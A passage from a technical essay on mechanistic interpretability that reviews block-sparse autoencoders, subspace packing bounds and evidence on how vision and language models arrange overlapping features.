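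The opposite mistake also occurs, since some three-dimensional blocks contained up to three unrelated line segments. Such a block can have a stable rank of 3 even though each of its features is one-dimensional. This is a reason to be careful with the average from DINOv3.

Four attempts to fix this by training a dictionary with blocks of different sizes failed. Larger blocks have longer readouts, so they are selected too often, and dividing each length by √b favors single directions instead. Jerpelea and Ananthram calculated that a mixed dictionary with the right assignment of features to blocks would have a lower error than one with equal blocks. Training doesn't find that assignment because moving a feature from one block to another raises the error for a long time before lowering it. So far, b has therefore been set once for the whole dictionary, and nobody has measured the mixture of dimensions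 in a real layer.

### Evidence from language models

Nearly all of this comes from vision and synthetic data. Fel and colleagues suspect that block sparsity is the wrong assumption for language, where features may depend on order or hierarchy. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) report the most detailed test on language models in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*. Their dictionaries also keep the blocks with the longest readouts, and are trained with a penalty that encourages each block to use fewer dimensions. They trained 4,096 blocks for each model, with dimension 6 and 20 active blocks for GPT-2, and dimension 8 and 10 active blocks for Mistral 7B.

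The blocks kept families of related words together better than single directions did. In GPT-2, Dalili and Mahdavi chose one block for each of ten families, such as weekdays, colours and countries, and used its six coordinates to predict which member of the family was present. The accuracy was 86.2%, against 68.9% for up to six directions from the best ordinary autoencoder. However, the blocks gave a slightly worse reconstruction, and written descriptions of when a block is active were less accurate than descriptions of single directions.

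In Mistral 7B, they chose a block that detects month names and gave the model sentences that repeat a month. Removing the block's subspace from the activation at the first mention lowered the probability of a month name at the repetition from 86.1% to 40.9%. For weekdays, it fell from 90.0% to 45.2%. Removing other blocks had little effect. The model thus relies on these subspaces, but about half of the probability remained, either because other blocks contain part of the feature or because the rest of the sentence reveals the category.

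These results don't tell us the dimension of features in language models. Dalili and Mahdavi also tried blocks of dimension 2, 4, 6 and 8, and the best choice depended on the test and on how many coordinates were active. The penalty on dimensions doesn't settle the matter either. On synthetic data with known features, ten-dimensional blocks that had learned one-dimensional features had an effective rank of 7.1 without the penalty and still 4.2 with it. (Their effective rank counts the singular values needed for 90% of the squared total, so it is not the entropy measure used for DINOv3.)

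The mixture of factor analysers in *From Directions to Regions* (2026), another design for language models, divides activation space into regions, each with its own low-dimensional subspace. Each activation belongs to one region, though which one may be uncertain, so in effect k = 1. The number of regions is therefore not the N of the packing problem, where several subspaces contribute to the same activation. In Fel and colleagues' toy test, this method had an R² of about 0.38, which rose to 0.88 when they allowed several of its learned subspaces to add up.

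Francel's SMixAE has small groups of coordinates that can be active together, much like blocks, but it first passes the input through a rectifier. It scored 0.71 on the same test, and 0.85 after Fel and colleagues removed the rectifier and made it select a fixed number of groups for every input. The subspaces these methods find in language models may well be useful, but the methods need changes before we can treat their output as a list of superposed features.

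One can also train an ordinary sparse autoencoder and then group its directions, as Engels and colleagues did. Goodfire, the interpretability company where much of the work on block-sparse featurizers took place, found several curved features in Llama 3.1 8B this way but considers the method inefficient.

### A trained dictionary against the packing floor

Take a dictionary of 32,768 directions arranged in three-dimensional blocks, which makes about 10,900 blocks, in a stream of width 768. The floor on the squared largest cosine is

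(10,900 × 3 − 768) / (768 × 10,899) ≈ 0.0038,

so some pair of blocks must have a cosine of at least 0.062. The largest three-dimensional dictionaries in the DINOv3 study had 32,768 blocks rather than 32,768 directions, and the floor for those is also 0.062. Both counts are far below 295,296, the most subspaces that can all overlap equally at this width. The count limit therefore doesn't rule out a perfectly even arrangement.

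Nothing suggests that training comes near one. Among 10,900 random three-dimensional subspaces, the largest cosine between two subspaces is about 0.09 for a typical pair and about 0.24 for the worst pair. Fel and colleagues don't report the overlap between their blocks, so we can't tell whether the blocks in DINOv3's dictionary overlap more or less than random subspaces.

Dalili and Mahdavi compared the 500 most active blocks in a GPT-2 dictionary of 2,048 six-dimensional blocks, keeping for each block only the directions that hold 90% of its variance. The largest cosine between two blocks had a median of 0.131 over all pairs. Random subspaces of five or six dimensions would have a median of 0.13 to 0.15, so the typical pair is about as far apart as a random pair. But about 200 of the roughly 125,000 pairs (0.16%) were above 0.5, which would almost never happen with random subspaces. The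 floor for the whole dictionary, if the blocks use all six dimensions, is 0.086.

Guaranteed recovery with k active blocks requires every cosine to be below 1/(2k − 1), a much stricter condition than any of these dictionaries can meet in practice. Dalili and Mahdavi include this condition in their model of activations. The table compares this limit with the packing floor.

| Dictionary | d | b | N | k | Cosine floor | Limit for guaranteed recovery |
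|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, Fel and colleagues (largest with b = 3) | 768 | 3 | 32,768 | 64 | 0.062 | 0.008 |
| GPT-2, Dalili and Mahdavi | 768 | 6 | 4,096 | 20 | 0.087 | 0.026 |
| GPT-2, the dictionary with measured overlap | 768 | 6 | 2,048 | 10 | 0.086 | 0.053 |
| Mistral 7B, Dalili and Mahdavi | 4,096 | 8 | 4,096 | 10 | 0.041 | 0.053 |

In the first three rows the floor is above the limit, so no arrangement of full-dimensional blocks could satisfy the condition. For the GPT-2 dictionary with 4,096 blocks, the condition would fail even if every block used a single direction, since the floor would then be 0.033. Only the Mistral dictionary could satisfy it. The construction from mutually unbiased bases gives enough eight-dimensional subspaces with a cosine of at most 0.044, but the largest cosine between a random pair of such subspaces is typically about 0.08. The reconstructions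 in these experiments must therefore be good either because typical inputs are easier than the worst case or because reconstructing well doesn't require selecting the correct blocks.

### Why the size of a dictionary is not a count of features

Researchers set the N in the table before training. Reconstruction keeps improving as N grows, so it gives no obvious point at which to stop. Description length includes a penalty for dictionary size, but divides it by the number of activations described. Under the formula that Fel and colleagues use, the largest three-dimensional dictionary adds about 87 bits per activation for ten million activations and about one bit for a billion. The best N therefore depends on the amount of data as well as on the network.

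With single directions, one feature can take up almost any number of entries. If only one direction may be active at a time, a circle needs 16 directions to bring the error down to 10% of its radius, even if coefficients may be negative. More generally, Dalili and Mahdavi prove that with fewer active directions than the feature has dimensions, the number needed grows at least like

(1/error)^((b − k)/k),

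where k counts the directions available to this one feature. For a three-dimensional feature and one active direction, halving the error roughly quadruples the number of directions.

A common training penalty encourages the same behaviour even when enough directions may be active. Sparse autoencoders often pay for the sum of the absolute values of their coefficients. A point of length 1 halfway between two perpendicular directions has coefficients of 0.71 and 0.71, which cost 1.41 together. A new direction that points straight at it costs only 1. Dalili and Mahdavi show that adding any such in-between direction lowers the average loss, although the original two already span the plane. (The proof doesn't cover autoencoders that simply keep a fixed number of directions.)

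In one of their synthetic tests, an autoencoder spread a 16-dimensional feature over about 32 directions when 64 could be active at once. When only 32 could be active, it used about 647 directions and reconstructed the feature poorly. In Mistral 7B, they found 77 directions of a published autoencoder that respond to month names. Their own block dictionary doesn't give the months a single entry either. Eight of its blocks respond to month names, and two of those account for 67% of the response.

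Merging makes the count too low. One GPT-2 block responds to days, months, years and seasons, which occupy separate regions of its six dimensions. As with the seven vectors in a heptagon, we can't tell from the geometry alone whether these are one feature for time or four features in a shared subspace.

The number of active blocks, k, is also a choice. A featurizer that keeps the 64 longest readouts has 64 active blocks for every image patch, whether the patch shows a plain wall or a crowded street. Jerpelea and Ananthram used 64 active three-dimensional blocks in DINOv3 and in CLIP, a vision model trained with captions, and found that most features were spread over several blocks. They had to remove quite a few blocks at once to affect a chosen feature. Setting k too high splits features even in the toy world, and nobody knows the true number for a real layer.

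## Whether trained networks spread their features apart

A language model's loss has no term for the angles between features, so training will spread features apart only if their overlap causes errors that raise the loss. In the blocks that Dalili and Mahdavi learned from GPT-2, the typical pair was about as far apart as two random subspaces, but a few hundred pairs were much closer.

Random directions already have an average overlap close to the floor, so the spread of the overlaps is more informative than their average. In a packing that meets the floor, every cosine has an absolute value of about 1/√d. For random vectors, the absolute values average 0.8/√d and have a standard deviation of 0.6/√d.

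### Overlap and the loss of wider models

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, propose that overlap between feature vectors explains why a language model's loss falls as a power of its size. They trained toy networks like those of Elhage and colleagues, but with features of unequal frequency. In many runs, the i-th most common feature was active with probability proportional to 1/i^α. They also changed the optimiser to either shrink the feature vectors or push their lengths towards 1.

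When the feature vectors shrank, a network represented roughly the d most common features and dropped the rest. The loss comes from the dropped features, and in the ideal case it falls as d^−(α−1). At α = 1.2, doubling the width lowers the loss by only 13%. When the vectors had lengths near 1, the network represented every feature and the vectors overlapped. The squared leak from one feature into another is about 1/d, so doubling the width halves the loss. In networks with 10,240 features, the measured exponents for this fall in loss with width were 0.89, 1.0 and 1.01 for three very different frequency distributions.

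The common features in these networks were better spread than random vectors. Liu and colleagues looked at the vectors longer than 1, which belonged mostly to common features. There were about d²/2 of these vectors, close to the largest number of lines that can all be equally far apart. Their mean squared cosine was near the floor, and in most networks their absolute cosines varied less than those of random vectors. Rare features were left with the remaining room, and their mean squared cosines were all above 1/d, with some close to 1. When frequencies were very unequal, even the common features' absolute cosines varied more than those of random vectors.

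The evidence from language models is weaker. Liu and colleagues treated each token as a feature and took its vector from the language-model head, the matrix that turns the final activation into a score for every token. Across OPT, Qwen2.5, GPT-2 and Pythia models, the mean squared cosine was roughly 1/d, although the data were too noisy to fit a line. Random vectors would give the same mean, and this comparison does not include the spread of the cosines, which supported the argument in the toy networks.

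They also fitted the models' losses and found that the part that depends on size falls as d^(−0.91 ± 0.04). This is close to the predicted 1/d, but wider models are usually deeper too, and Liu and colleagues expect depth to account for a similar share of the loss. Shi and colleagues point out that the measurements concern the head and don't identify what makes the whole network's loss fall.

### The angles between token embeddings

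Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, measured the cosines between all pairs of token embeddings in dozens of open language models. Guha summarises each model by a threshold, the mean cosine plus two standard deviations, which is meant to separate chance similarity from meaningful similarity. The models fall into two classes:

- In one class the threshold is above 0.2 and the mean cosine is usually between 0.1 and 0.9. These models tend to be narrower, and nearly all of them use the same matrix for embeddings and output.
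- In the other class the threshold is below 0.1 and the cosines cluster tightly around zero.

Guha concludes that models in the high-threshold class don't use superposition in their embeddings. But a large mean cosine may be harmless. Adding one fixed vector to every embedding raises all the cosines. If the embedding matrix also produces the output, this adds the same amount to every token's score, which doesn't change the probabilities the softmax computes from those scores. Garg and colleagues' crowded construction with untied readouts shows a similar effect inside the network.

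To estimate how many directions fit, Guha optimised sets of 2,000 to 32,000 vectors to make their largest cosine δ small, and fitted the formula

N ≤ d × e^(dδ²/C), with C ≈ 1.29.

The usual formula from the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which has no factor d in front, was off by 975% on average when refitted to the same data, compared with 8% for the new formula. For Llama 2 7B, with width 4096 and a threshold of 0.0645, the new formula gives about two billion directions. Guha's published estimates use a version with four fitted constants, which gives 40 million.

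The formula describes what one optimiser found, so it is not an upper bound, despite the inequality sign. At width 4096 and δ = 1/64, it gives about 8,900 lines, but the Kerdock frame has more than eight million. Guha also uses the threshold in place of the largest cosine, even though some pairs of embeddings exceed the threshold by design. Oddly, the calculated capacity therefore increases as a model's embeddings overlap more.

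The token embeddings of Llama 2 7B seem to be less evenly spread than random vectors. By Guha's measure, random vectors at width 4096 have a cosine threshold of 2/√4096 ≈ 0.031, about half the trained embeddings' threshold of 0.0645. Guha argues that training packs embeddings more tightly than chance, because only about 277 random vectors could keep every cosine below 0.0645, while Llama 2 7B has 32,000 tokens. But some pairs of those tokens' embeddings also have cosines above 0.0645. Guha also observes that training largely preserves the near-orthogonality of the randomly initialised embeddings.

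In the low-threshold class, larger models have vectors that are closer to orthogonal. Guha suggests that this may reflect a tradeoff that puts reliable readouts ahead of extra capacity, but leaves other explanations open. Few of the models are wider than 6,000. Width alone would produce the same trend, because the threshold for random vectors falls from 0.044 at width 2048 to 0.022 at width 8192.

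All of these measurements concern embedding vectors. Guha notes that it is a hypothesis that features deeper in the network have similar angles, and the angles between subspaces could differ from both.

### Subspaces when there is room to spare

The most direct evidence that training separates whole subspaces comes from small transformers. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) generated sequences from five hidden processes running in parallel and merged their outputs into single tokens, so the data did not label each process's contribution. To predict the next token, a model must track two numbers for each process. It could store them in five separate planes, which takes 10 dimensions, or represent every joint state of the five processes, which takes 242.

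Models of width 120 learned the separate planes. The number of dimensions needed to hold 95% of the variance fell to about 10 during training, whereas the joint representation would have needed 135. A model of width 480, which had ample room for the joint representation, behaved similarly. Models also learned the separate planes when the processes influenced one another, as long as their hidden states were independent given the tokens seen so far.

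Every prediction here depends on all five processes, so any overlap between their planes would always cause interference. The planes also fill only a twelfth of the narrower model's width. Shai and colleagues therefore show what training does when separation is useful and the model has plenty of room for it. Their experiment doesn't test what happens when Nb exceeds d and the subspaces have to overlap.

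### Directions that are closer than chance

*Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on the vision transformer DINOv2 and compared the inner products of its learned directions with those of random vectors and of a near-optimal packing. The learned directions were further from the packing than the random vectors were, but they should have been closer if training had spread the features apart. Most pairs were weakly correlated, but some directions formed tight clusters, and others were almost exactly opposite, such as those for white and black shirts.

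Some of this may come from the autoencoder. Because it minimises squared error, it probably places more directions where the activations vary most, and it can split one feature into several similar ones. The comparison is still evidence against the idea that the directions we find in networks approximate a Grassmannian packing.

A more basic objection to thinking of features as merely packed is that replacing their directions with another nearly orthogonal set could lose information. For example, the months lie in order around a circle, and if they were shuffled, January would no longer be next to February. A list of features and their largest cosine leaves out this order. It is unclear how common such order is. Engels and colleagues searched about 2,000 clusters in Mistral 7B, and only the days and months formed clearly interesting shapes.

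Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, found meaningful angles in a larger study. They used a survey in which 1,750 Americans rated 360 words on scales such as soft–hard and beautiful–ugly. For each of 32 scales, they built a direction in Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 70B by averaging the differences between ten pairs of antonyms. The words' positions along these directions correlated with the human ratings, at more than 0.3 for the weakest scale and more than 0.8 for the strongest. When people rated words similarly on two scales, the directions for those scales also tended to have a higher cosine.

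If the 32 directions were orthogonal, any three components would explain 9.4% of their variance. The top three explained more than 45% in the smaller model and more than 33% in the larger one. When Kozlowski and Boutyline pushed a word's activation towards "beautiful", the word's ratings on other scales also shifted, roughly in proportion to the cosines between the directions.

This shows that the angles matter for steering, but not necessarily that the underlying features overlap. Suppose each of two scales is the sum of a shared good–bad direction and an equally long direction of its own, and all three directions are orthogonal. The two scales then have a cosine of ½, although the features they are made of don't overlap. Averaging antonyms could easily produce such mixtures, since "beautiful" and "soft" are both pleasant words.

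### When overlap helps

Most of the bounds treat interference as an error, which is reasonable if features are independent. Elhage and colleagues found that correlated features behave differently in toy models. The network kept them orthogonal if there was room, placed them as close together as possible if there was less, and merged them into their main shared component if there was less still. It made features that tended not to occur together interfere, preferably with negative inner products.

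A small calculation, done here, shows why. It takes the earlier example of two on/off features in one dimension, each on with probability p, but lets them be correlated, so that both are on with probability q. We compare two arrangements:

- **Opposite directions,** +1 and −1, read through a ReLU. As before, this fails only when both features are on, so the expected squared error is 2q.
- **The same direction,** with both vectors of length 1/√2. When both features are on, each readout is ½ + ½ = 1, which is correct. When only one is on, both readouts are ½. The expected error is p − q.

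If the features never occur together, q is zero and putting them in opposite directions adds no error. Sharing a direction gives a lower error once q exceeds p/3, meaning that when one feature is on, the other is on more than a third of the time. With p = 0.01, moving independent features from opposite directions to the same direction raises the error from 0.0002 to 0.0099. If each feature is on half the time when the other is on, the same change lowers the error from 0.01 to 0.005.

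*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson et al., 2026) studies this effect with real text. Its features are the 10,000 most frequent words in WikiText-103, excluding common function words. Each input lists which of these words appear in a block of 20 lines or paragraphs, and the network has to reconstruct the list from at most about a thousand numbers.

Their explanation starts with a linear network. Let G be the table of inner products between its feature vectors. After training, G is a projection onto the directions in which the inputs vary most. If the inputs vary only in those directions, then Gf = f for every (centred) input f, and row i of this equation reads

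Gᵢᵢfᵢ + Σ Gᵢⱼfⱼ = fᵢ, with the sum over all j ≠ i.

The interference is therefore exactly (1 − Gᵢᵢ)fᵢ, the part of the feature that its own vector doesn't supply. This arrangement also uses shorter vectors, whose squared lengths add up to d, compared with N for N unit vectors. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, therefore favours it.

The same pattern appeared in networks with a ReLU. At width 200, related words formed clear clusters, which faded at width 800 and came back when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay. Liu and colleagues found that weight decay reduces superposition, which seems to conflict with this result, but their features were independent. With no shared variation to exploit, a network could shorten its weight vectors only by dropping features.

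The months formed a circle because neighbouring months tend to appear in the same texts. No month was orthogonal to the others, yet a linear decoder recovered them with an R² of 0.98. "December" also helped reconstruct "Christmas". When all twelve months were present, their contributions to "Christmas" nearly cancelled, so a text that only listed the months did not trigger a false reading.

The clearest case of helpful interference is "Beatles". The network barely reconstructed this word when it appeared alone, but in real texts its R² was above 0.5. In 81% of the validation samples that contained "Beatles", the other words improved its reconstruction. Because the network relies partly on those other words, it would probably fail to reconstruct "Beatles" in a text about something else. Results on real texts therefore overstate the network's capacity to recover features in unusual combinations.

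The two mechanisms coexist. In one network of width 800, Prieto and colleagues counted 522 words that a linear decoder recovered with an R² of at least 0.5, and 4,073 that needed a nonlinear decoder. The 522 were the most frequent words. Some of them may be easy to decode linearly because each has a dimension almost to itself, so 522 shouldn't be taken as the number of words that benefit from interference.

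Ordered shapes can also arise without correlation. Prieto and colleagues also trained a network to predict the direction from one American city to another, using data in which no two cities occurred together more often than chance. The network arranged the cities as a map. When they kept only the two map coordinates, accuracy fell from 98% to 93%, and when they removed only those coordinates, it fell to 22%. The network uses the map as a single two-dimensional feature, whereas the month circle in the word network consists of twelve overlapping one-dimensional features.

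### Curved features that fill part of a subspace

The largest cosine can also overstate interference between features that don't occur together by accident or design, but are simply curved. It describes the worst direction in a subspace, and a curved feature may seldom or never point that way. If feature j contributes a vector xⱼ to the stream, its mean squared leak into the readout of feature i is

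tr(PᵢCⱼ), where Cⱼ is the average of xⱼxⱼᵀ.

If xⱼ has length 1 and is equally likely to point in any direction in its subspace, Cⱼ is Pⱼ/b and the leak is the overlap divided by b, as before. Otherwise, the leak depends on which directions the feature uses.

In the curve-detecting block that Fel and colleagues found in InceptionV1, for example, the strongest of the three planes containing the loops holds 59% of the variance and the weakest holds 12%. Suppose another feature's subspace shares one direction with the 12% plane and is otherwise orthogonal to the block. The largest cosine between that subspace and the block is then 1, the worst possible value. But if the loops are circles, no vector on the curve has more than √0.12 ≈ 0.35 of its length along the shared direction, which limits the leak to 0.35. If the shared direction were in the 59% plane, the leak could reach 0.77.

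A plain circle gets almost no such benefit, because it passes through every direction in its plane. Even with only seven evenly spaced days, at least one day lies within 13° of any line through the centre, so the largest leak from a day is at least 97% of the maximum set by the largest cosine.

Curvature can also help when a later layer reads the feature. If that layer picks the nearest point on the curve, only the part of a small leak that lies along the curve changes the value it reads. For a leak in a random direction, that part has on average half the leak's squared length in a plane and a sixth in six dimensions. A linear readout that returns all the coordinates still picks up the whole leak. Shi and colleagues note that some quantities in language models vary along curves, but that we don't know how common such features are.

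### Which features share dimensions

The two sides conflict less than they seem to. The lower bound on average overlap holds for any collection of equal-dimensional subspaces, whether or not the features are correlated. Training can't reduce the average below this bound, but it can affect which pairs overlap, and a packing with equal overlap between all pairs is only one possible arrangement.

For example, we can divide a stream of width 4096 into 1,024 orthogonal four-dimensional blocks and put three planes in each, at 60° to each other. The resulting 3,072 planes form a tight fusion frame, so their average overlap is at the floor. But their largest cosine is ½, and the floor for that is 0.013.

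This arrangement scores poorly on worst-case packing, but if the three features in each block never occur together, 1,024 features can be active at once without interfering with each other. The active plane in each block has a readout of full length and the other two have readouts of half that length, so a threshold can tell them apart. If all cosines were equal to the floor instead, a tied readout with a tolerance of 0.5 would be guaranteed to work for at most 39 active features. The advantage disappears when two features from the same block are active, because each then shifts the other's readout by half its own length.

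Mutually exclusive features still need some separation so that the network can distinguish which one is active. But they can have a much larger cosine than features that occur together, and a single limit δ for all pairs ignores this difference.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) found this kind of sharing between subspaces in Llama. The study looked for the 16-dimensional subspaces that hold the parts of a calculation, such as the starting month, the number of months to add and the answer. Subspaces for the answer in different tasks overlapped far more than 1,000 random pairs did, especially around layers 16 to 20. The starting values and the numbers to add also shared subspaces just before layer 18, where the main computation happens. A prompt usually poses only one such problem, so the overlap causes little interference, and it may let the model use the same addition circuit for several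 tasks.

It is less clear that co-occurrence shapes the arrangement as a whole. In the DINOv2 dictionary, *Into the Rabbit Hull* found a correlation of 0.28 between how often two directions were active together and how similar they were, which accounts for 8% of the variation. The true relationship may be stronger, because a single correlation mixes opposing effects. Features that occur together may need to be orthogonal or aligned, depending on how much room there is. Sparse autoencoder training also discourages activating two similar directions at once, since one of them usually captures most of what the two would capture together. But on this evidence, we can't reliably predict the angle between two features from how often they occur together.
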